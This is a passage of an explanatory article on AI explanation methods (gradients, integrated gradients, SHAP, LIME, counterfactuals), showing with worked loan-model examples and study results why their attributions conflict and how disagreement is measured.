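# Conflicting and incorrect explanations of AI models, and what it would take to validate explanation methods

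## What explanation methods compute, and three ways they can fail

Explanation methods are procedures for working out why an AI model gave a particular output. A trained model is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns an output f(x). For a loan model, the features might be an applicant's income, savings and debts, and the output a score that the lender compares with a cut-off. For an image classifier, the features are pixel values and the output is a score for a label such as "wolf". Training adjusts the numbers inside f until its outputs match the known answers in a set of examples. A large model can contain millions of these interacting numbers, so even its developers cannot find the reason for an output by reading the code.

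A model can reach a correct output for a bad reason, because many functions give the same answers on familiar inputs but different ones elsewhere. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, but it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A second version, which they trained after removing many such words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the model that did worse on the web pages.

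The same researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it returned "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its outputs, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which patches of each picture had driven the output, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The flaw was planted and easy to recognise once highlighted, but the experiment shows how explanations are supposed to help people notice when a model relies on the wrong cue.

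The students saw a post hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree. The students' explanation was a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. For an image, these numbers can form an attribution map, a picture with one value per pixel.

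### Who relies on explanations

Developers use explanations to debug models, and auditors can use them to look for features that a model should not depend on. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a radiologist who trusts a cancer diagnosis more after learning that it was based on tissue she had also judged suspicious. It also lists scientific discovery as a use, where a researcher hopes that attributions will point to unknown genetic factors in a disease. For people affected by a decision, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that an explanation should help them understand the decision, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better result next time.

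Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. Feature attribution was the most common choice (70.6%). The leading goals were understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust (58.8% each), followed by debugging (52.9%). Only three people (8.8%) mentioned compliance with regulations. Of the respondents, 44.1% complained that they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is small and may over-represent people who like these tools, so the percentages are rough. Understanding patterns in data is a demanding goal because it requires an explanation of a model to be informative about the data.

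Compliance will probably matter more soon. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. Deployers are the organisations that use a system. The requirement does not apply yet. The EU postponed it in July 2026 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as creditworthiness assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The quoted sentence does not specify which explanation method a provider should use, if any, or how anyone would check that its explanations are right.

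### Gradients and integrated gradients

A toy loan model makes the methods easier to compare. Its score is the smaller of two ratings, x₁ for income and x₂ for savings, so f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂). An applicant with an income rating of 1 and a savings rating of 3 gets a score of 1.

The gradient for a feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a very small amount. Raising the applicant's income rating by 0.01 raises her score by 0.01, while raising her savings rating doesn't change it, so the gradient is 1 for income and 0 for savings. An image classifier has one gradient per pixel. Practitioners often multiply each gradient by the feature's value, by analogy with a linear model, where each feature adds its coefficient times its value to the output.

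A gradient measures only how a model's output responds to very small changes in its input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. Suppose x is an applicant's income and f(x) is their score. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would have been 0 instead of 1 with no income. The zero gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes in income, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that income played no part in the score.

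Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of whatever the model responds to. For images they suggest a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, computes the gradient at points along the way, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average for each feature by the distance that the feature has travelled:

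IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat-topped example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average gradient is ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives income an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) for any function that is smooth almost everywhere, a property they call completeness. In the two-rating model with baseline (0, 0), income is the smaller rating all along the path, so income gets 1 and savings get 0.

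### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, they divide the output among features. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. Start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

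φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all n features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the two-rating model, we set an absent feature to its baseline value of 0. If income comes first, the score stays at min(1, 0) = 0, and adding savings raises it to 1, so savings get all the credit. If savings come first, income gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets ½.

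Most real models need a value for every feature, so one has to decide what the output is when a feature is missing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which sets v(S) to the expected output given the known features, E[f(z) | z_S = x_S]. The attributions then account for the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. That expectation is hard to compute exactly, so a common shortcut fills in the unknown features from other people's data, as though features were independent. For a linear model, the shortcut makes the attribution of feature i its weight times its distance from the mean, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]). If a score rises by 0.02 for every £1,000 of income, and the average income is £40,000, an applicant on £30,000 gets an income attribution of −0.2.

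Lundberg and Lee also prove that Shapley values are the only attributions that add up over features, match the model's output, give nothing to absent features, and never lower a feature's share when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The theorem holds for a fixed definition of "absent" but does not supply one.

### LIME, LRP and counterfactual explanations

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the paper with the wolves, treats the model as a box that one can only query. It first breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It then makes many altered copies by deleting random words or greying out random patches, obtains the model's output for each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Finally it fits a linear model g to those outputs, and the coefficients of g are the explanation.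 In symbols, LIME picks the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of which parts it kept, and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is a weight that shrinks with the distance D from the original input. The width σ sets how quickly it shrinks, and Ω(g) limits the number of parts in the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues are frank about the limits. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no list of patches can explain that, because the colour is everywhere. And if the model curves sharply even close to the input, no linear g may fit it well.

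Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats a neural network's output as a total amount of relevance and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, commonly in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays the same.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change the output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who is turned down with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000. One decision can have several valid counterfactuals, and the smallest change is not always the most useful, since some features are harder for a person to change than others.

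### Disagreement, misstatement and false conclusions

Explanations can fail in three ways that are easy to run together.

Two explanations of the same output can disagree on the top features, the order of the features, or the sign each feature gets. The table shows such a disagreement for the two-rating model.

| Method | Income | Savings | What the number measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | Effect of a very small change at the applicant's ratings |
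| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | Share of the score gained when both ratings rise together |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | ½ | ½ | Share of the score gained, averaged over the order of arrival |

An explanation can also misstate what the model computes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, construct a rule that does this, as a warning. It divides the output among the features in proportion to the size of their contributions, ignoring the signs. Suppose income adds 3 to a linear loan score and debt subtracts 1, for a total of 2. The rule assigns 1.5 to income and 0.5 to debt. These add up to the correct score, but debt appears to have helped the applicant. Researchers call the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes its faithfulness. Claims of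 faithfulness need to specify a test, because this rule would pass a test of whether the attributions sum to the output but fail a test of whether their signs are right.

Finally, an explanation can be true of the model and still support a false conclusion about the data or the world. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure varies with age for reasons unrelated to the disease, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. An attribution that gives weight to age describes the model correctly, but a doctor who concludes from it that age is associated with the disease is wrong. Age is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. This is a failure of explanation correctness, the truth of the specific claim that someone uses the explanation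 to support.

Disagreement between explanations does not by itself prove that any of them is wrong. In the two-rating model, integrated gradients and Shapley values give different results, but both follow their own definitions exactly and account for the full score. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. A conflict proves an error only when both explanations answer the same question and that question has one right answer. For the linear loan score, one such question is whether the debt raised or lowered the score compared with having no debt. Attributions of +0.5 and −1 cannot both have the right sign, but the conflict does not show which is wrong. Finding out requires using the model to compute the score without the debt. That score is 3 instead of 2, so the debt lowered the score and +0.5 has the wrong sign.

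Agreement between methods proves just as little. For the flat-topped income model, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and a straight line through the model's outputs for incomes between 1.5 and 2.5 also has a slope of zero. A lender might take the second zero as confirmation that income did not matter, but neither method covers the range of incomes where it does. The blood pressure case is worse because more methods share the problem. Haufe and colleagues point to proofs that gradient-based methods, LRP, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations can all assign importance to features like age. The doctor's conclusion would still be false even if all of them agreed.

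## How disagreement is measured and how common it is

Explanations of AI outputs can conflict in four situations. Two methods can give different attributions for the same output of the same model, as gradients and Shapley values do for the two-rating loan model. One method can give different attributions when its settings change or when it is run again. A single input can have several valid counterfactual explanations. And two models of similar accuracy can produce the same output in different ways, so even a perfect method would explain them differently. Readers need to know what varied and what stayed fixed to interpret a figure for how often explanations disagree.

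### What practitioners count as disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, all of whom used LIME, SHAP or gradient-based methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same output, and 21 (84%) had often run into disagreements. The 84% is the share of people who recalled frequent disagreements, so it doesn't measure how often explanations conflict.

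The researchers also asked the 25 participants what counts as a disagreement. Twenty-one said that two explanations disagree when their top features differ, 19 when a top feature has a different sign, and 18 when the top features are in a different order. Sixteen looked at the order of particular features, such as whether salary matters more than credit score. One participant had seen a difference in sign between two explanations of a loan denial, where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other. Twenty-four said that raw values from different methods are not comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of the output.

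### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, which they revised little between their first version and the 2024 journal version that supplies the results below. For two explanations A and B, let T_A and T_B be the sets of k features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs. Let r(f) be the rank of feature f in an explanation and s(f) its sign. Four of the measures are shares of the top k:

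Feature agreement = |T_A ∩ T_B| / k

Rank agreement = |{f in both sets with r_A(f) = r_B(f)}| / k

Sign agreement = |{f in both sets with s_A(f) = s_B(f)}| / k

Signed rank agreement = |{f in both sets with the same rank and the same sign}| / k

The remaining two compare the order of m features that the user chooses, which can be all of them:

Rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σ (r_A(f) − r_B(f))² / (m(m² − 1))

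Pairwise rank agreement = (number of feature pairs in the same order) / (m(m − 1)/2)

The rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, calculated with the formula for rankings without ties. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Take two invented explanations of one loan score, with k = 3:

| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Age (+0.30) | Age (−0.25) |
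| 2 | Debt (−0.20) | Savings (+0.15) |
| 3 | Income (+0.10) | Debt (−0.10) |

Age and debt appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only age has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Only debt has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is also 1/3. No feature matches on both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. If the model has only these four features, with savings fourth in A and income fourth in B, the rank correlation is 0.4 and four of the six feature pairs are in the same order. Agreement between these two explanations therefore ranges from 0 to 2/3, depending on the measure.

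### Conflicts between methods

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), and four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. For methods that need samples, they used enough that adding more would hardly have changed the explanations, so random noise is not the main cause of the conflicts.

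| Data | Models | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants, 7 features) | Logistic regression, random forest, boosted trees, neural network | For the neural network, 14 of 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants |
| German Credit (loan applicants, 20 features) | The same four types | Similar or stronger disagreement than on COMPAS |
| AG News (news text, words as features) | A neural network for text | Rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs, with k = 11 |
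| Photographs | ResNet-18, an image classifier | Rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP on image regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on pixels |

The amount of conflict depended somewhat on the type of model. On both tabular datasets, explanations of the neural network conflicted at least as much as those of logistic regression. Explanations of the random forest and the boosted trees showed similar levels of conflict, though only LIME and KernelSHAP apply to those models. Which methods agreed depended on what each one computes. The plain gradient consistently matched SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input consistently matched integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs conflicted.

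The image results are hard to compare. LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions that people had outlined in advance, while the gradient-based methods ranked tens of thousands of pixels. A photograph usually has few outlined regions, which makes agreement easier, so the difference in agreement may be due more to the use of regions or pixels than to the methods themselves.

Some of the scores also look different when compared with chance. Two lists of five features picked at random from COMPAS's seven would share 3.6 on average, for a feature agreement of 0.71. Krishna and colleagues count scores below 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement, so two methods could nearly reach the cut-off on this dataset by chance. Rank agreement by chance would be only 0.14. For the news text, where eleven words are about a quarter of an average item, random lists would have a feature agreement of about 0.25. The plain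 gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input reached 0.61, which is well above chance but far from full agreement.

The same problem occurs with medical images. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), two methods applied to one model can highlight different regions of the same tissue slide, and explanations can also change with the scanner and the stain. A 2026 study in *Diagnostics* applied LIME, SHAP and two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, to three networks that look for cancer in lymph node tissue. Grad-CAM++ overlapped most with 2,847 annotations by pathologists, with a mean overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, while SHAP did best on a test of faithfulness to the model. The best method therefore depended on the standard. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) summarises the study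 under the claim that the tools "cannot agree on what matters most", but the overlap and faithfulness scores compare each method with an outside standard rather than with the other methods, so they don't measure how often two methods highlight different tissue.

### Conflicts between runs and settings

For the applicant in the two-rating model, integrated gradients assigns 1 to income and 0 to savings when the baseline is (0, 0). With the baseline (2, 0), it assigns −½ to income and 1½ to savings. Both pairs are calculated correctly and add up to the same change in the score. They differ because the baselines differ, so a result reported without its baseline is incomplete.

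Claims that a model has stable explanations face a similar problem. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's attribution maps from an earlier and a later stage of training, using 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. They measured overlap as the area both maps highlighted divided by the area at least one map highlighted, so an overlap of 1 means that the highlighted area did not change.

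| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both compute their maps from gradients inside the network, but InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that anyone claiming stability must name the method, just as anyone claiming statistical significance must name the test. They overstate the result when they describe a complete reversal of the ranking, because ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods. Training also changed the networks between the two stages, so some of the changes in the maps may accurately reflect changes in the networks.

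A stable explanation does not show that a model is sound. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) covers 2,958 runs in which models for tissue images adapted to new data during use. Some adaptation methods left the explanations almost unchanged but made the models less accurate or their confidence less reliable.

### Several valid counterfactuals for one input

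Two counterfactual explanations can differ completely and both be true. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender who tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had identified as male. The lender has said that he prefers explanations with fewer changes, but he gives her the longer one because the shorter one would reveal that gender affected the decision.

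Hinns and colleagues define a counterfactual as cherry-picked if it is not the best available one by the provider's real criterion. An auditor sees only the provider's stated criterion, which the provider can choose after seeing the results. In one of their examples, the counterfactual with the fewest changes alters gender and income, while the closest one by distance alters income, age and type of employment. Both criteria are reasonable, so a lender who wants to keep gender out of the explanation can state distance as the criterion.

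Randomness also makes it harder to detect a provider that keeps sensitive features out of its explanations. The researchers used DiCE, a program that swaps in feature values from other people's records, first for one feature and then for more, until the model's output changes. It returns the first set of changes that works, so the result depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. For each of 100 combinations of seeds, they ran it on census data once with all features open to change and once with the sensitive features held fixed. In 25 of the 100 comparisons, the restricted search needed fewer changes on average, although having fewer features to choose from would be expected to make it need more. An auditor therefore cannot infer from the number of changes that the provider excluded the sensitive features.

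Checking more cases helps when the auditor has the full procedure. In another test, a provider claimed to give counterfactuals with the fewest changes but secretly avoided changing sex, relationship and marital status. The auditor found no discrepancy in the first ten cases, but eight of the first 100 had a counterfactual with fewer changes than the one provided.

### Equally accurate models

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and one linear model, a logistic regression, on each of 24 datasets. The study compared SHAP feature rankings between pairs of models on test cases where all five models gave the same yes-or-no answer. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the linear model. In 76.8% of comparisons,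 at least one of the top three features differed.

On COMPAS, the tree-based model XGBoost and the logistic regression both rated certain defendants as high-risk, but the main feature was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for the logistic regression. Both explanations may be right, because they describe different functions. A defendant who wants to contest the decision needs the explanation of the model that made it. The conflict is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what predicts reoffending, since the models' similar accuracy gives little reason to prefer one explanation.

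The 35.4% needs some care because the models matched only in their yes-or-no answers, so one could have been 51% confident and another 99%. Their average accuracy differed slightly, at 79% for logistic regression and 82–83% for the tree-based models. The study computed SHAP values exactly for trees but estimated them by sampling for logistic regression, and this difference may account for part of the gap between the two averages. With LIME, on five datasets, that gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

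Thackshanaramana regards a controlled comparison as the strongest evidence. With the same training data, XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37, while two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. The lack of any variation suggests that changing the seed produced identical models, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary retraining. Neural networks did vary, and 34.4% of comparisons between two of them had a correlation below 0.5.

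### Near-ties and attributions close to zero

Rankings can make small differences look large. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated credit scores from a known linear formula and trained five models that predicted them with low error. The formula implies average SHAP values of 37.5 for credit inquiries, 31.25 for length of history, 25 for credit utilisation and 24 for late payments. All five models reproduced the order of the top two, but two models swapped the bottom two. One of these, a support vector machine, gave them values of 22.9 and 22.7. That swap alone lowers its rank agreement with the formula from 1 to 0.5, although the difference would hardly matter to a lender.

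Attributions close to zero make this worse. Suppose a model has 20 features and two methods agree perfectly on the three that matter, but each method gives the other 17 tiny values in random order. Seven places in each top-10 list then go to features that barely affect the output. The expected feature agreement is 0.59 and the expected rank agreement is 0.34, so both would count as disagreement by the 0.75 cut-off. Krishna and colleagues found that rank agreement fell as they lengthened the lists. This would be expected if unimportant features filled the lower places, though real conflicts could also cause it.

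They also tried a softer measure that gives partial credit when two explanations give a shared feature nearby ranks. In the invented loan example, it raises rank agreement from 0.33 to 0.56. It also raised agreement on COMPAS, but across their softer measures, disagreement was only slightly lower. Near-ties therefore inflate some of the disagreement figures, but they cannot explain why a feature has a large positive attribution in one explanation and a large negative one in another. Publishing the attributions along with the ranks would let readers distinguish near-ties from such conflicts.

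### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, roughly half from universities and half from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network. The researchers had picked pairs that conflicted strongly, and 68% of responses said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Participants then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7.0%. In 38% of cases they answered that it depends.

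Of the reasons participants gave, 33% concerned the method's theory or publication date, 32% were that an explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Relying on intuition is risky when the purpose is to find mistakes. Someone who expects a wolf classifier to rely on the animal would reject an explanation that highlights snow, even when the classifier uses snow.

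The paper reports that 86% of respondents used ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements in their own work. That figure covers only the 14 people who said they encountered such disagreements. Seven relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear approach. The other two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

### Is agreement evidence of truth?

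One response to conflicting explanations is to trust an explanation when several methods agree on it. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) defends a version of this idea, drawing on the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If methods with different weaknesses reach the same result, that result is unlikely to come from any one weakness.

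Agreement between methods can confirm their explanations only if the methods have the same goal and different sources of error. If one method explains a single decision and another describes the model's overall behaviour, their agreement would not confirm either. Schuster and Boge add that each method should be reliable by itself, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. Otherwise two methods could agree because they give much the same explanation whatever the model does.

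How often two methods are right when they agree depends on the sources of their errors. Suppose a model has ten features and each method names the wrong top feature 30% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong features, both methods are right in 49% of cases and agree on a wrong feature in 1%, so they are right 98% of the time when they agree.

Now suppose that in 20% of cases a shared flaw leads both methods to the same wrong feature. In the remaining cases each errs independently 12.5% of the time, so each method's overall error rate is still 30%. The methods now agree in 81% of cases instead of 50%, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. When they agree, they are right only 75% of the time, barely more than the 70% for one method alone.

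In practice, explanation methods can agree because they share a flaw. The pairs that agreed best in the experiments by Krishna and colleagues were closely related, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, so their agreement adds little evidence that either is right. LIME and KernelSHAP look more independent, but both query the model with artificially altered inputs. Hinns and colleagues describe earlier work that exploited this with models that are biased on real data but not on altered inputs. For example, a lender's model could use gender for real applicants and a harmless rule for all other inputs. LIME and KernelSHAP would then both leave gender out, and their agreement would make the false explanation more convincing.

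Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations can be incorrect, and they present no new data on how often consistent explanations are correct. They still call consistency "in general the only available means" of making explanations more trustworthy, because the true explanation is usually unknown. That is too strong for specific claims, such as whether debt lowered an applicant's score, because one can check these on the model itself.

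## Why methods give different answers about the same model

Explanation methods often conflict because they answer different questions about the same output. A loan model small enough to check by hand shows how. Let x₁ be an applicant's income in units of £40,000, and x₂ her savings in units of £10,000. Her score is

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2·x₁) + 0.6·x₂

The score rises with income up to £20,000 (x₁ = 0.5), and income above that makes no difference. Savings add 0.6 for every £10,000, without limit. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and savings of £10,000 has the input (1, 1) and scores 1 + 0.6 = 1.6.

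Her income is well above the cap, so a slightly different income would not change her score. The gradient is therefore (0, 0.6), which ranks savings first. Shapley values with the baseline (0, 0) rank income first. The score is the sum of an income part and a savings part, so income contributes 1 and savings 0.6 regardless of the order in which the features are added. Integrated gradients also gives (1, 0.6), because the gradient for income is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, for an average of 1.

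Both rankings are correct. The gradient shows how the applicant's score would change if her finances changed slightly, while the Shapley values show how much income and savings each contribute to the difference between her score and that of someone with neither. If she wants a higher score, she should save more, even though most of her current score comes from her income.

Rankings by gradient also depend on the units. Another applicant has an income of £16,000, which is below the cap. His gradient is 2 for income, measured in units of £40,000, and 0.6 for savings, measured in units of £10,000, so income ranks first. If the lender measured both in units of £10,000, the gradient for income would be 0.5 and savings would rank first, although neither the model nor the applicant had changed. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline avoid this problem, as Sundararajan and Najmi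 (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. With those methods, a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline determines whom the applicant is compared with. For this model, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree in every table row that has a baseline.

| Calculation at (1, 1) | Income | Savings | Question it answers |
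| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 | 0.6 | How fast would the score change if she earned or saved slightly more? |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | Why does she score 1.6 when someone with no income or savings scores 0? |
| Baseline (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | Why does she score 1.6 when someone with £20,000 of income and no savings scores 1? |
| Baseline (0, 2) | 1 | −0.6 | Why does she score 1.6 when someone with no income and £20,000 of savings scores 1.2? |

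The last row gives her savings a negative contribution, although savings never lower a score in this model. The contribution is negative because she has less saved than the person in the comparison. The calculation is correct, but a reader who took it to mean that savings count against applicants would be wrong.

Zero is a common baseline, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that an all-zeros baseline can produce odd results because the meaning of zero may be arbitrary. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.2 to every man's score. If the lender codes women as 0 and men as 1, a woman's gender gets an attribution of 0. If the lender swaps the codes and adjusts the model to match, the attribution becomes −0.2. With the average as the baseline, her attribution is the same under either coding.

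Sundararajan and Najmi see the choice of baseline as useful flexibility. A rejected applicant cannot change her age, so they suggest a baseline with the same age. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers the features she can change. But a lender who wanted to hide the role of income could choose the baseline (0.5, 0) and truthfully report an attribution of zero for income.

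When no single baseline stands out, one can compute attributions against many people and average them. According to *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), this average is exactly what SHAP gives when it fills in unknown features from other people's data. It usually differs from the attribution computed against the average person. Suppose half of the other applicants have no income, half have £40,000, and none have savings. Income gets an attribution of 1 against the first group and 0 against the second, so the average is ½. But income gets 0 against the average applicant, who earns £20,000. The two calculations are guaranteed to match only if the model is linear.

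Even with the same baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ, as they did for the two-rating model, because integrated gradients raises the features together and Shapley values raise them one at a time. This matters only if the effect of one feature depends on another. Sundararajan and Najmi use the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0), where the output is 216. Integrated gradients divides the output in the ratio 5 to 1, giving 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂. For the Shapley value of x₂, the output rises by 1 if x₂ is raised first and by 216 − 125 = 91 if it is raised last, so x₂ gets the average of 46 and x₁ gets the remaining 170.

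### LIME's neighbourhood, samples and seed

With LIME, the user also has to decide which altered inputs count as close to the original. In its basic form, LIME alters an input by deleting features. The loan model has only two features, so there are four possible versions of the applicant, with scores of 0, 1, 0.6 and 1.6. A linear formula fits all four exactly, so LIME returns (1, 0.6) however it weights them.

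The weights matter when no linear formula fits the copies exactly. In the earlier model whose score is the smaller of two ratings, the applicant scored 1 with ratings of 1 and 3, and every copy with a deleted rating scores 0. Suppose LIME weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D² is the number of deleted ratings, and doesn't penalize longer explanations. It then gives each rating a coefficient of q/(1 + q), where q = exp(1/σ²). The coefficient is 0.98 for a width of σ = 0.5, 0.73 for σ = 1, and close to ½ for very large widths. For small widths, it approximates the effect of deleting one rating from the original input, which lowers the score by 1, while for large widths it approximates the average of that effect with the other rating present and absent. KernelSHAP fits a linear formula to the same four copies, but its weights force the formula to match the model's scores for the original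 input and the empty one exactly, so each rating gets ½.

A variant called C-LIME adds random noise to the features instead of deleting them. If the noise in the loan model is Gaussian with standard deviation s for both features, then with unlimited samples the coefficient for income is 2·Φ(−0.5/s), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This is the slope of 2 below the cap, multiplied by the share of noisy copies whose income falls below the cap. The coefficient for savings is 0.6 for any s.

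| Width s | Income | Savings | First feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | Savings |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.60 | Savings |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | Income |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Income |

The order changes at a width of about 0.95. A narrow neighbourhood gives nearly the same result as the gradient, while a wider one includes more people whose income is below the cap, as well as people who could not exist. At a width of 1, about one copy in six has a negative income, and the formula's scores for these copies affect the explanation.

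Real runs use a limited number of samples, so the random seed affects the result too. At a width of 1, the coefficients for income and savings are nearly tied. With 100 samples, about 44% of runs put savings first, and with 5,000 samples about 15% still do. At a width of 0.5, fewer than 1% of runs with 100 samples get the order wrong. Taking more samples would eventually settle the order for a given width, but it wouldn't help the user choose a width.

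### Two ways to remove a feature

Shapley methods have two standard ways to fill in a missing feature, such as an applicant's income when only her savings are known. Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values use incomes drawn from all applicants. Conditional (or observational) Shapley values use incomes drawn only from applicants with the same savings.

The difference is clearest when one feature duplicates another. Suppose a lender records an applicant's declared income, x₁, and the income in her tax records, x₂, both as differences from the average, so both have mean 0. The two are always identical in the data. The model uses only the declared income, so f = x₁. The table gives the expected output for an applicant at (1, 1), depending on which features are known.

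| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

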